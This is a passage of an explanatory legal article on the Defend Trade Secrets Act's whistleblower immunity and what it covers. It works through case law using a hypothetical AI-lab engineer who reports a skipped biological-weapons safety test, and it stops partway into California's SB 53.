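# Trade secret law and the line between whistleblowing and leaking to a competitor

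## What trade secret law protects and why whistleblowers needed an exception

Trade secret law is the branch of intellectual property law that protects valuable business information for as long as its owner keeps it secret. Common examples are manufacturing processes, formulas, source code and customer lists. A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in exchange for publishing the invention. The owner of a trade secret doesn't have to publish or register anything, but has rights only against people who obtain, use or disclose the information wrongfully.

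Trade secret law in the United States was mostly state law until recently. Nearly every state has enacted some version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model statute, and a federal criminal law has also applied since 1996. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA) gave owners the right to sue in federal court. It also gave immunity to individuals who disclose an employer's trade secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney in order to report a suspected violation of law. No comparable immunity covers an individual who discloses a trade secret to a rival company.

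The difference matters for companies that develop advanced AI systems (AI labs). Much of what they own is secret know-how, and they also make safety promises to the public and sometimes to one another. An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a lab has broken such a promise, and a competing lab may have the most reason to care.

### The definitions

Under Section 1839 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, a trade secret can be any "financial, business, scientific, technical, economic, or engineering information" in any medium, including formulas, prototypes, procedures, and computer code. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

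The part about people who could profit replaced a reference to "the public" in 2016. The Senate Judiciary Committee explained in its report on the bill, *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016* (2016), that the change was meant to match state law. In practice, what matters is whether competitors know the information. A training trick that every other lab already uses is not a trade secret, even if nobody else knows about it.

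A trade secret's owner can sue for misappropriation if someone acquires the secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that somebody got it by improper means. The owner can also sue for misappropriation if someone discloses or uses the secret without the owner's consent, having obtained it improperly or known that it came with a duty of secrecy. "Improper means" covers theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage, and breaching a duty of secrecy or inducing someone else to breach one. Reverse engineering and independent discovery are lawful.

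These definitions best fit an employee who takes secrets to a competitor. Graves and Katyal (2021), in *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion*, trace two standard disputes back to the nineteenth century. In the more common one, a company sues a departing employee and perhaps the new employer too. In the other, it sues a former business partner. In both, the plaintiff complains that a rival now knows the secret. Because a trade secret is valuable only while competitors don't know it, telling a single competitor can destroy most of its value even if nobody else learns it.

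The definition of misappropriation has no exception for good motives or harmless recipients. An employee who hands a secret file to a fraud investigator has disclosed it without consent while under a duty of secrecy. Read literally, the definition covers her as well as an employee who sells the file.

### An engineer with three pieces of information

Suppose an engineer at Lab A discovers that the company released a model without running a test it had promised to both the public and a competitor, Lab B. The test would have measured how much the model helps someone trying to build a biological weapon. No statute required Lab A to make the promise. The engineer has three pieces of information: the fact that the test never happened, the logs of the testing Lab A did carry out (which show the gap), and details of how Lab A trained the model. She obtained all three at work, under a duty of confidence.

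The training method is the easiest to classify. It is technical information that competitors would pay for, so it is a trade secret if Lab A restricts access to it and makes its staff sign confidentiality agreements.

The logs are harder to classify. The prompts Lab A wrote, its scoring method and the record of which safeguards failed could all help a rival. Lawyers call knowledge of what does not work "negative information", and it can be valuable because it saves a competitor from repeating failed attempts. According to the litigator Maxwell Pritt, Judge Alsup, a federal judge in California, recognised that trade secret law does not protect even valuable negative information if it is the sort of practical insight that becomes part of an engineer's general skill, or if the literature already contains it. A file of raw results looks less like general skill than a remembered lesson does, so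 this limit probably helps the engineer little once she copies the file. Other lines in the logs, such as dates and the blank where the biological-weapons test should be, have no obvious use to a competitor.

Lab A would presumably still claim the whole file as a compilation, since courts accept that a combination of individually unprotected elements can be a trade secret. Graves and Katyal answer that this holds only where the elements form a unified process, and that compiling facts of a kind the law does not protect does not make them protected. Their answer works well for a list of workplace injuries, the example they had in mind, but less well for test logs, because the prompts, scores and scoring rules in them belong together.

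Graves (a trade secret litigator) and Katyal (a law professor at Berkeley) argue that a company cannot own, as a trade secret, the mere fact that it did something wrong. The statute's examples of trade secrets are all things a business develops in order to compete, and none resembles an accident, a violation of law or an embarrassing event. A rival may enjoy or even advertise a competitor's disgrace, but that is not the economic value the statute means. Only an "owner" can sue under the DTSA, and nobody can buy, sell or license an event. If a factory leaks a pollutant into a river, for example, they say the pollutant's chemical formula might be a trade secret, but the fact that it leaked is not.

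Companies have argued the opposite, and the government has done so on their behalf. When journalists asked the Department of Labor for injury reports that employers had filed, the department replied that a competitor could use total hours worked and a head count to work out a firm's capacity and productivity. Lab A could similarly argue that if Lab B knew about the skipped test, it could estimate roughly how many weeks Lab A saved and perhaps infer something about its release schedule. The definition of a trade secret lends some support to this argument because it includes "business" information and potential value, and its list of examples is not exhaustive.

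Federal judges in northern California rejected the department's argument in two injury-data cases in 2020. But those cases concerned whether the data were "confidential" under public-records law, and the employers lost largely because regulations already let workers share the reports. A court-appointed special master in a discrimination suit against Microsoft drew a more relevant distinction, between information that could improve a competitor's business and information that could only damage a reputation. The missing test is mostly the second kind. Graves and Katyal have the stronger argument on the bare fact, but the statute doesn't expressly exclude wrongdoing, and they concede that courts sometimes side with the companies.

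Two practical problems remain even if they are right. First, a company decides for itself what to call a trade secret, and the label stands until a court removes it, often after years of expensive litigation. Second, an accusation without evidence may not persuade anyone. In *Erhart v. BofI Holding* (2020), a case about a bank employee who took company files, a federal court in California acknowledged that whistleblowers often need documents to support their allegations. The engineer will therefore be tempted to bring the logs so that people believe the fact.

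### What a lawsuit can cost

An owner who proves misappropriation under the DTSA can ask for money and an injunction, a court order that may forbid actual or threatened misappropriation and require steps to protect the secret. The injunction may not simply bar someone from taking a job, and any conditions on a new job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation and "not merely on the information the person knows". The owner can also sue under state law, and some states allow broader orders. In extraordinary circumstances, a court can order the seizure of property before the defendant hears of the case. The Senate committee expected courts to use this remedy when, for instance, someone is about to pass the secret to a third party.

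A court can award the trade secret's owner the actual loss caused by the misappropriation, plus any unjust enrichment not already counted in that loss. Alternatively, it can set a reasonable royalty, the price of a licence. If the misappropriation was willful and malicious, the court can add exemplary (punitive) damages of up to twice that award and order the defendant to pay the owner's attorney's fees.

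Suppose the training method reaches Lab B and Lab A proves a loss of $40 million. Lab A can recover $40 million in compensation and up to twice that, $80 million, in exemplary damages. The maximum is therefore $120 million before legal fees, but it drops to $40 million without a finding of willfulness and malice. If Lab B also saved $10 million in research costs not counted in Lab A's loss, compensation in a suit against Lab B would be $50 million and the maximum would be $150 million.

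Courts do grant awards on this scale. ALTO Litigation's *January Trade Secrets Litigation Brief*, a law firm's monthly digest, reports that a federal appeals court upheld an award of about $194 million against Tata Consultancy Services, including more than $100 million in punitive damages. In a Delaware case against a company founder and two executives who had copied files to start a competitor, the court found about $25 million in lost profits and ill-gotten gains and doubled that amount.

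An engineer could not pay 120 million dollars in damages, and one who went only to a regulator would have caused very little loss, because no competitor would have learned the secret. The damages formula therefore matters little to her. She has more to fear from the suit itself, which could leave her with legal bills, a court order to return the documents, and a harder time finding her next job. The DTSA lets a court award attorney's fees to a defendant if the owner brought the claim in bad faith, but she would receive that money only at the end of the case, if at all.

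Such suits are common. ALTO Litigation cites a count by Lex Machina, a legal analytics company, of more than 1,500 trade secret cases filed in federal courts in 2025, the most in a decade. More than 80 percent of federal trade secret cases include a DTSA claim. Among cases that reached trial between 2023 and 2025, the median took 1,124 days, or about three years. The count does not separate whistleblowers from ordinary defectors, and surely most defendants are ordinary defectors. But it does show that suing a former employee over trade secrets is a familiar option for companies, and that many lawyers know how to bring such a case.

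### When disclosure is a crime

Theft of trade secrets is also a federal crime, under section 1832 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18*. A prosecutor has to prove more than a civil plaintiff does:

- The information is a trade secret related to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, or intended for it.
- The defendant knowingly stole, copied, transmitted or received it without authorization. Attempts and conspiracies count too.
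- The defendant intended to convert the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner.
- The defendant intended or knew that this would injure the owner.

An individual faces a fine and up to ten years in prison. An organization faces a fine of up to $5 million or three times the secret's value to the organization, whichever is greater. That value includes the research costs the organization avoided. If the secret is worth $40 million to the organization, the maximum fine is $120 million.

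Prosecutors have used the statute to prosecute the theft of AI secrets. A jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, a more serious offence that involves benefit to a foreign government. According to ALTO Litigation's summary of the evidence, he copied and transferred 1,255 internal Google documents over the twelve months from May 2022. The prosecution said that during the same period he was working for technology companies in China or setting up his own.

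The engineer at Lab A is in a different position, mainly because of the third element. The economic benefit need not be her own, so it is no defence that Lab B paid her nothing. But if she sends Lab B one sentence about the missing test because she is alarmed, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that she meant to benefit anyone economically, and might not even be able to prove that the sentence contains a trade secret. If she attaches the training method, her alarm explains much less of what she did. If she takes the same material to the authorities instead, she gives no one an economic benefit. A genuine whistleblower was therefore always more likely to face a civil claim, which does not require this intent, than a criminal prosecution.

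### The exception before 2016

Congress considered whistleblowers when it made trade secret theft a federal crime in 1996. Under the original section 1833, preserved in an amendment note in the U.S. Code, the chapter did not prohibit people from reporting a suspected violation to a federal, state or local government body with "lawful authority with respect to that violation". This protection was weak because it limited only the federal chapter, which at the time gave employers no right to sue. Section 1838 expressly left state remedies alone, so an employer could still sue under state law. Employees also bore the risk of reporting to an agency that lacked authority over the violation, and the section did not mention consulting a lawyer first.

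An employee facing a state-law claim had to rely on a public policy exception that judges had developed case by case. Peter Menell, a law professor at Berkeley, describes it in *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). The Restatement of Unfair Competition, an influential summary of American case law, made the exception depend on what the information was, why the person disclosed it, and how she obtained it. Some courts also required whistleblowers to prove that they had handed over only relevant material. An employee could find out whether she met such a test only by defending a lawsuit.

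The cases that Graves and Katyal collect show how unpredictable this was. In *E.A. Renfroe & Co. v. Moran* (2007), former employees of an insurance contractor had given copies of about 15,000 documents on suspected claims fraud to a lawyer, a state attorney general and the FBI. An appeals court upheld an injunction that stopped them from using or disclosing the copies. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011), another appeals court acknowledged the idea of a public policy exception but ruled against the employee, reasoning that anyone who invoked it would have to show why taking the documents was reasonably necessary. In 2012, a district court in Florida ruled for an employee who had given copies to her own attorney for a fraud claim. Several of these disputes depended on confidentiality agreements rather than trade secret statutes, which matters because the 2016 immunity is from liability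 under trade secret law.

### Menell's proposal and the 2016 act

Menell proposed basing the exception on who receives the information. His article *Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection*, which circulated before the *California Law Review* published it in 2017, proposed what he called a sealed disclosure to a trusted intermediary. He summarised the proposal in *Deterring Corporate Fraud from the Inside*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, while the DTSA was still pending. Federal officials are already accountable for unauthorized releases of trade secrets, attorneys already owe their clients a duty of confidence, and courts already accept filings under seal. If an employee reports through them, the authorities can examine the evidence without competitors learning the secret, so the owner loses nothing that trade secret law exists to protect. Judges would no longer need to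 weigh motive against necessity in each case. Menell also wanted confidentiality agreements to include a notice of the safe harbor, because most employees had never heard of the judge-made exception.

His second reason was that companies and their lawyers had begun to sue whistleblowers as a tactic. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, told the Judiciary Committee much the same. *Whistleblowers Win Big in the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (Wilmoth, 2016) recounts that the Center described threats of counterclaims over trade secrets, some of them pretexts and others based on a legitimate concern. Both he and the Center were arguing for the amendment, so their claims of a trend deserve some caution, but even a few cases like *Renfroe* could frighten people.

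Senators Patrick Leahy and Charles Grassley turned the proposal into an amendment. The committee accepted it by voice vote, without objection, on January 28, 2016. Grassley said that whistleblowers "won't be slapped with allegations of trade secret theft when responsibly exposing misconduct". The Congressional Record's *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2015* (2016) shows that the Senate passed the whole bill 87 to 0 on April 4. The bill became law on May 11.

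The amendment replaced the old reporting clause in section 1833 with the present immunity. The immunity applies under "any Federal or State trade secret law", which closes the gap that had made the 1996 clause so weak, and Congress amended section 1838 so that the immunity overrides state remedies. The official who receives the report no longer has to belong to an agency with authority over the violation. The immunity also covers disclosures to attorneys and in sealed court filings. A disclosure to an official or attorney must be confidential and made solely to report or investigate a suspected violation. Freedom to Tinker's *The Defend Trade Secrets Act and Whistleblowers* (2016), a post by an active opponent of the DTSA, called the provision narrow but potentially useful.

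Lab B is not on the list, and Menell's reasoning would hardly support including it. Its staff owe Lab A no duty of confidence like an attorney's, and no judge has sealed what they read. They are also the people the definition of a trade secret refers to, those who could profit from knowing the secret.

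## The conditions of the federal immunity, one by one

The immunity is in section 1833(b) of Title 18, among the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* provisions. It protects a confidential disclosure only if the person making it meets every condition that applies to such disclosures.

Judges have applied these conditions in only a modest number of cases. The best-known rulings come from federal trial courts, and most decide whether a lawsuit may continue rather than who should win it. These rulings don't bind other judges, so a whistleblower in California can't rely on a ruling from Ohio.

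### An individual, and only under trade secret law

"An individual" means a human being, whether or not they work for the company that owns the secret. Michael Pircio, the defendant in *FirstEnergy Corp. et al v. Pircio* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, 2021), worked for Clearsulting, a consulting firm that helped the power company FirstEnergy comply with financial reporting rules. The secrets he disclosed belonged to FirstEnergy. By the same reasoning, the immunity would cover a tester at an outside firm that evaluates Lab A's models.

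A company can't claim the immunity, which could hurt a rival that receives an insider's information and takes it to the authorities. *Sigma Corporation v. Island Industries, Inc* (2023), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee, is an example. Island and Sigma competed in welded outlets, a kind of pipe fitting. A Sigma employee told Island who Sigma's suppliers were. In 2017 Island sued Sigma under the False Claims Act, which lets private parties sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it. A jury awarded about $24.3 million in damages plus $1.8 million in penalties.

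Sigma then sued Island and its president for misappropriation. Judge Jon McCalla dismissed the claim because Sigma hadn't shown that it took reasonable measures to keep its supplier list secret, and he did not discuss the immunity. If Sigma had guarded the list better, section 1833(b) would have given Island no defence, because it protects only individuals. Island's president might have had a defence for whatever he personally told the government.

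The immunity bars only claims under trade secret law, not other claims such as one for taking property. In Pircio's case, it barred one claim under the DTSA and another under Ohio's trade secrets statute.

The immunity covers both criminal and civil liability. Before charges are filed, however, a whistleblower depends on the prosecutor's discretion, according to WilmerHale's *2024 Trade Secret Update* (2024), a law firm's client alert. In March 2024, the federal prosecutor's office for northern California began offering non-prosecution agreements to people who report certain crimes it doesn't already know about, including intellectual property theft. They must come forward voluntarily, give substantial assistance, and disclose any crimes they took part in. The program is more useful to someone who joined in the wrongdoing than to an engineer who only noticed it.

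### Disclosing, acquiring and using

A trade secret can be misappropriated by acquiring, disclosing or using it, but the main immunity clause mentions only disclosure. An employer can therefore argue that a whistleblower is immune from liability for handing over files but not for taking them. Troutman's *How Safe Is That Harbor* (2019), a law firm's advice to companies, recommends drawing this distinction.

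FirstEnergy and Clearsulting brought two trade secret claims against Pircio. In the summer of 2020, prosecutors indicted the speaker of the Ohio House in a case that involved a former FirstEnergy subsidiary. According to the companies, Clearsulting fired Pircio on July 30, and he then downloaded 57 files from a shared online workspace, including some unrelated to his assignments. He gave documents to his lawyer, who passed them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Judge J. Philip Calabrese assumed that the files were trade secrets but still dismissed both claims.

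Calabrese began with the phrase "improper means". Acquiring a secret is misappropriation only if someone got it by such means. The examples in the statutory definition include breaching a duty of secrecy but not going beyond one's access permissions. Pircio hadn't breached a duty of secrecy, because the statute immunizes the only disclosures he made. Calabrese added that the companies' reading could lead to the nonsensical result that a whistleblower would have immunity for disclosing a secret to the government but not for having obtained it.

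The practical argument is convincing. The argument from the definition is weaker, because the definition only "includes" those examples, and a list introduced by that word usually isn't complete. Calabrese also remarked that the complaint didn't contain the word "theft". An employer that alleges theft, with facts about a borrowed password or a locked cabinet, might get a different ruling from another judge.

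Using the secret is more clearly outside the immunity. Calabrese discussed *Sorensen v. Polukoff* (2020), in which a federal court in Utah applied the immunity to disclosures that the defendants had made to a lawyer and the Department of Justice about possible health care fraud. The plaintiffs also alleged that the defendants had used the secrets to solicit patients and encourage malpractice claims, and the court refused to extend the immunity to that use. The Lab A engineer could likewise make a protected report and still be liable for using the training method in a later job at Lab B.

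A rule at the end of the section preserves liability for acts that other law prohibits, "such as the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means". FirstEnergy and Clearsulting argued that the immunity therefore does not cover improperly obtained files. Calabrese disagreed. He read the rule as leaving other statutes, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, in force alongside the immunity. He dismissed the hacking claim too, because the appeals court above him applies that law to hackers and not to employees who misuse access they already have. The Supreme Court adopted a similarly narrow reading three months later, in *Van Buren v. United States*.

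In an earlier case, *1-800 Remodel v. Bodor* (2018), a federal court in California instead let an anti-hacking claim proceed against an employee who had taken a laptop and forwarded company documents to her personal email address. According to Troutman, the court noted that she hadn't established that the anti-hacking law was a "trade secret law". *Van Buren* makes such a claim harder to bring over files that an employee was entitled to open, but breaking into a folder that is closed to her is still hacking, whatever she finds there.

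### Who may receive the secret

The statute doesn't define "in confidence". Disclosure to a lawyer should satisfy the condition because of the lawyer's professional duties. A complaint to an agency is less certain, because the agency might publish it or forward it to the company for a response. Bodor said she took the documents so that she could report 1-800 Remodel to the California board that licenses building contractors. The court wouldn't dismiss the trade secret claim, partly because nothing before it showed whether she had complained in confidence. A request for confidential treatment at the top of her complaint would have been useful evidence.

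Telling a journalist meets neither the confidentiality condition nor the recipient condition. Arnold & Porter's *Whistleblowing and the Media* (2025) reports that a federal court in Illinois also refused to treat disclosure to the media as protected in a dispute over a confidentiality agreement.

The official may be federal, state or local, but not foreign. Lawyers often describe this condition more narrowly than the enacted text does. Senator Leahy told the Senate that it covered disclosures to "law enforcement or an attorney", and IPWatchdog's *Seven Steps to Address Trade Secret Misappropriation by Whistleblowers*, a guide for employers, also refers to "law enforcement authorities". Under the enacted text, a scientist at a federal standards agency is a government official even though she has no enforcement role.

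A disclosure can reach the official "either directly or indirectly". Pircio's disclosure was indirect because his lawyer dealt with the SEC. The phrase may also cover intermediaries who aren't lawyers, but that is less settled.

The statute refers to "an attorney" and doesn't require the whistleblower to hire one, so a first consultation should count. Read literally, the phrase could arguably include a rival company's lawyer. The statute also covers "investigating" a suspected violation, which is what an employee does when she shows documents to a lawyer to find out whether her company broke the law, even if she ends up reporting nothing. A lawyer who then sends the documents to an agency is also an individual making a confidential disclosure to an official, so the immunity should protect the lawyer as well.

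### The only permitted purpose

Employers focus most of their arguments on the word "solely". In the statute, it describes only the purpose of the disclosure, not why an employee took the documents or how she feels about her employer. An employee who is furious about losing her job can still disclose a file solely to report a crime. The companies suing Pircio told Judge Calabrese that Pircio's motives might not be entirely pure. Calabrese replied that this made no difference when the complaint didn't allege that Pircio had disclosed the files more widely than the statute permits.

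Bodor's conduct was harder to interpret. She had threatened a sex discrimination claim, and she filed a charge after the company refused to settle. Soon afterwards she used confidential company information in complaints to a state agency. When she learned that the company was investigating whether she had falsified her hours, she forwarded dozens of documents to her personal email, deleted information from her work account and photographed other material with her phone. An employer could see this as an attempt to gain leverage. The court didn't decide whether it was, and let the case continue because it couldn't yet tell what her complaints were about.

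A Pennsylvania court did much the same in *Garcia v. Vertical Screen* (2020), where a dismissed employee had emailed confidential documents to himself. It was not yet clear which documents he had taken, whether his lawyer ever received them, or whether he had been investigating unlawful conduct. The court left those questions for discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over evidence.

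Taking too many documents can also undermine an employee's claim to have acted for a single purpose. In *Thermo Fisher Scientific v. Arthur* (2023), a federal court in Missouri wrote that an employee could not claim immunity for keeping thousands of documents when "arguably only a fraction" related to the alleged violations. WilmerHale lists this ruling with a similar one from Georgia, *Argos USA v. Young* (2019).

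The statute doesn't limit how many pages an employee may disclose. Menell, who proposed the immunity, wrote on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that making lay employees prove they had provided only relevant information would discourage them from coming forward. But the Missouri court was discussing documents the employee had kept, and because the immunity covers disclosure, it doesn't protect an employee for a file that never goes to a lawyer or an official. An employee who copies a whole drive just in case is therefore in a worse position than one who copies forty pages and gives them all to her lawyer.

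The last condition is a "suspected violation of law". A suspicion is enough, so a whistleblower who turns out to be wrong keeps her immunity. The clause doesn't require the suspicion to be reasonable, although a judge would probably doubt the stated purpose of someone whose suspicion made no sense. The suspicion must concern a violation of law, which is a serious limit for anyone who wants to report a broken promise.

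### Court filings and retaliation suits

The immunity also covers a trade secret in a complaint or other document that an individual files in a lawsuit "or other proceeding", if she files it under seal so that the public can't read it. Sealed filings don't have to meet the single-purpose requirement, which applies only to confidential disclosures, and the lawsuit doesn't have to concern a violation of law.

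Another paragraph of the statute covers employees who sue their employer for retaliating against them for reporting a suspected violation. Such an employee may give the trade secret to her attorney and use it in the case if she files every document containing it under seal and does not otherwise disclose it without a court order. This provision goes further than the main clause because it permits use as well as disclosure, but the right to sue for retaliation must come from another law.

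*Christian v. Lannett* (2018) shows that the immunity is much easier to claim when the employee has already sued. Wendy Christian sued the drug company Lannett for discrimination after it fired her. During discovery she produced more than 22,000 pages of company documents, which she had also given to her lawyers. Lannett then brought a trade secret claim against her. She had taken the documents before the DTSA existed, so only the later disclosure to her lawyers could support a claim under it. The court dismissed that claim, reasoning that she had made the disclosure under a discovery order in a suit about violations of federal employment law. Lannett had offered no facts to suggest that she or her lawyers meant to show the secrets to anyone but Lannett.

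The ruling helps employees, but it is narrow. Judge Calabrese, who was looking for precedents in Pircio's favour, thought it had limited application at best because of the court order and the early date of the taking.

A worker named Gibson sued Insomnia Cookies over unpaid wages in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, and in September 2024 he produced some of the company's financial records from 2020. The next month the company added a DTSA claim against him. ArentFox Schiff's *DTSA Statute of Limitations and Reasonable Diligence in Employee Trade Secret Misappropriation* reports that the court rejected his argument that the three-year time limit had run out, because the company first learned of the taking when he produced the records. The court also found grounds to infer that he had accessed them without authorization, although nobody alleged that he had used the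 data. A worker who produces documents in his own case can therefore give his employer both the evidence for a claim against him and several more years to bring it.

Owners also have to pay attention to sealing. In the pipe-fitting case, documents that named Sigma's suppliers became trial exhibits in the fraud suit. Sigma said it had repeatedly asked Island to mark documents as confidential, but it never asked the court to mark or seal them. Judge McCalla counted that against Sigma when he decided it hadn't protected its secret. A whistleblower shouldn't rely on such carelessness, because the immunity for court filings requires her to file under seal.

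### The employer's duty to give notice

Employers must tell employees about the immunity in any contract that governs trade secrets or other confidential information. They can do this in the contract itself or by referring to a separate policy document that explains how to report suspected violations. For this purpose, "employee" includes individual contractors and consultants. The duty applies to contracts signed or updated after May 11, 2016.

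An employer that omits the notice can't recover exemplary damages or attorney's fees under the DTSA from an employee who didn't receive it. IPWatchdog cites *Xoran Holdings v. Luick* (2017), in which a federal court in Michigan applied the rule against the trade secret owners.

In the earlier example, Lab A loses $40 million. If the engineer had leaked the training method to Lab B, outside any immunity, Lab A could normally ask her for up to $120 million plus legal fees. If Lab A hadn't given her the notice, the most it could get from her under the DTSA would be $40 million, with no legal fees. Lab B would still owe the same amount, because the rule protects only the employee. The rule also limits only federal remedies, so Lab A could still ask for whatever extra damages state law allows.

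These penalties are modest, and they do little for a whistleblower who caused no loss. The immunity doesn't depend on the notice, so it also covers employees who have never heard of it. But giving notice can limit an employer's contract claims, which employers may not expect. Because Clearsulting had written the immunity into Pircio's employment agreement, Judge Calabrese ruled that the company couldn't sue him for breach of contract over disclosures that the immunity protects. The judge left any other alleged breaches to the state courts.

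### Who has to prove the immunity

The most important disagreement about section 1833(b) is over how early in a lawsuit a judge should consider the immunity. If a whistleblower has to litigate for years first, the immunity may come too late to help her. The disagreement began with *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), the first reported decision on the provision.

Timothy Loftus had worked for the insurance company Unum since 1985. In September 2016, Unum's in-house lawyers interviewed him for an internal investigation into how it handled claims. Over the following days, cameras recorded him leaving the building with boxes, a briefcase and a shopping bag full of documents. He also took a company laptop, which he later returned, but he refused to give back the documents. Loftus's lawyer said he had received them to analyse his client's legal position and whether Unum was complying with a settlement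 with regulators. Unum sued for misappropriation and for conversion, the civil wrong of taking someone else's property.

Judge Timothy Hillman refused to dismiss the trade secret claims. He treated the immunity as an affirmative defence, which the defendant must raise and prove. A judge deciding a request for dismissal at the start of a case looks mainly at the plaintiff's complaint and assumes its factual claims are true. Unum's complaint didn't show which documents Loftus had taken, whether his lawyer had all of them, or whether he planned to do anything else with them. Loftus also hadn't filed a whistleblower suit that might have supplied those details.

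Hillman then ordered Loftus and his lawyer to deliver all the documents to the court, destroy every copy and state under oath whether anyone else had received any. The order rested only on Unum's conversion claim, which Loftus had conceded was at least plausible. Conversion isn't trade secret law, so Loftus might have had to surrender the documents even if he had proved the immunity at the outset.

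Menell thought the court had made a serious mistake. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog he argued that an immunity ends a case before the defendant has to pay for a defence. He compared it to the qualified immunity of police officers, which the Supreme Court has described as "immunity from suit" rather than a "mere defense". He proposed that an employee should state under oath that she disclosed the documents in confidence to an official or attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation. The employer would then need concrete evidence that she had shared them with someone else or for another purpose. Otherwise, the trade secret claim would end. Menell also objected that the order gave Unum early warning of a possible investigation. Whistleblower suits under the False Claims Act normally begin under seal, partly so that the government can investigate without alerting the accused company.

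Lawyers for employers answer that a person's purpose is a question of fact and that a company needn't take a whistleblower's word for it. Troutman advises companies to test every element of the immunity "aggressively". Their concern is reasonable, because a company that sees an employee carry out boxes of papers during an investigation doesn't know where he will take them. By the time it has concrete evidence that he showed them to a competitor, the secret may be worthless.

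The statute's text partly supports each side. Menell's best support is a sentence in section 1833(a) that he didn't quote in his post. It provides that the federal trade secret chapter "does not prohibit or create a private right of action for" a disclosure that complies with the immunity. On that wording, the owner has no federal claim. But the immunity clause bars holding someone liable, which isn't quite the same as barring a lawsuit. Congress also wrote no rule about who must prove what, so the sworn statement and the demand for concrete evidence are Menell's additions. Courts usually expect a person who relies on an exception to show that it applies, and qualified immunity, which Menell uses as a comparison, is also a defence that the official has to raise.

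Courts have been siding with employers on who bears the burden of proof. WilmerHale cites rulings from Texas in 2021 and Tennessee in 2022 that require the defendant to establish the immunity. Even Judge Calabrese, who ruled for Pircio, wrote that the immunity was "without question" an affirmative defence.

Yet Calabrese dismissed the trade secret claims at the outset, because the companies had attached to their own complaint a letter in which Pircio's lawyer stated that his client had shared company documents only with counsel and, through counsel, with government officials. The companies suggested that discovery might uncover some other purpose. Calabrese called this speculation and refused to allow a "fishing expedition". In practice he came close to the result Menell wanted, since an employer with only a suspicion about motive couldn't proceed with the claim.

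A better-advised employer would leave the letter out of its complaint. IPWatchdog tells companies to "be first to court" because the complaint limits what the judge can consider. It notes that in four early cases, the only employee to establish the immunity at the outset was Christian, who had sued first. A partial remedy is that a judge may consider a document the defendant supplies if the complaint refers to it and it is central to the claim. The statute also doesn't prevent a judge from taking sworn statements and deciding the immunity before opening the rest of the case to discovery. That would be the most sensible reading of section 1833(b). The whistleblower would have to prove that she qualifies, but she wouldn't have to wait three years to do so.

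No judge in *Unum* ever ruled on whether Loftus qualified for the immunity. The docket on PacerMonitor, a service that tracks court filings, shows that Loftus and his lawyer filed affidavits on December 27, 2016. Unum filed an agreed dismissal on February 23, 2017, four months after it sued.

A whistleblower also bears the burden of proof only for her own defence. *9th Circ. Ruling Exposes A Flaw In Federal Trade Secrets Law* (Wiseman and Weikel, 2026) describes a July 2026 appeals court decision in *Comet Technologies v. XP Power* that threw out a $40 million verdict and $17 million in attorney's fees. The trial judge had wrongly told the jury that the defendant, rather than the plaintiff, had the burden of proof on a central element of the DTSA claim. The case concerned the definition of a trade secret, not the immunity. But the same appeals court covers California, where Lab A would have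 to prove that its test logs are trade secrets before the engineer had to prove anything about her purpose.

### A checklist for the Lab A engineer

Suppose the engineer wants to show a federal official evidence that Lab A never ran the biological-weapons test. She still works there and can open the test logs as part of her job.

| Condition | How it applies to her |
|---|---|
| An individual | She qualifies, and so would a contractor. Lab B would not. |
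| Trade secret law | The immunity answers a federal or state trade secret claim. Lab A could still sue her for taking its property. |
| Disclosure | She should copy only files that she is allowed to open, and use none of them in a later job. |
| Official or attorney | She can show the logs to a lawyer, who can send them to a federal, state or local official. |
| In confidence | The lawyer should ask the agency in writing to keep the report confidential. |
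| Sole purpose | The logs show the gap in testing. Details of the training method don't, so she should leave them behind. |
| Proof | If Lab A complains, the lawyer's reply should state exactly who received the documents and why, as the letter in Pircio's case did. |
| Court filings | Any court document that contains the logs must go in under seal. |
| Notice | If her contract is recent and neither it nor a policy it refers to mentions the immunity, Lab A can't recover exemplary damages or attorney's fees from her under the DTSA. |
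| Suspected violation of law | Uncertain, because no statute required Lab A to promise the test. |

She can satisfy most of these conditions by being careful and hiring a competent lawyer. But the last one depends on whether she can identify a law that Lab A may have broken when it skipped a test it had only promised to run.

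## Whether an AI safety breach counts as a violation of law

The Lab A engineer can choose who sees the test logs and which files she copies, but she can't control whether Lab A broke a law. This condition will decide most cases involving AI labs, because labs have made most of their safety promises voluntarily, and breaking a promise to another lab isn't in itself a violation of law. If the engineer suspects only that Lab A broke such a promise, section 1833(b) doesn't protect her for giving a trade secret to an official, even if she meets every other condition.

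AI employees complained about a similar gap in whistleblower law before any state regulated the most advanced models. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help the employees because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

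State legislatures have since made some safety failures illegal. The federal immunity refers to "law" without limiting it to federal or criminal law, so a suspected breach of a state statute is enough, even if the fine is small.

### How SB 53 turns promises into duties

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a document that describes how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The statute doesn't prescribe any particular safety test, so Lab A can decide which tests to promise. But if its framework says that it will test whether every new model can help with biological weapons, skipping the test violates the statute.

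The act also imposes three other duties that matter to a whistleblower:

- Before or when it releases a new model, a large developer must publish a transparency report that summarises its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the other steps it took under its framework.
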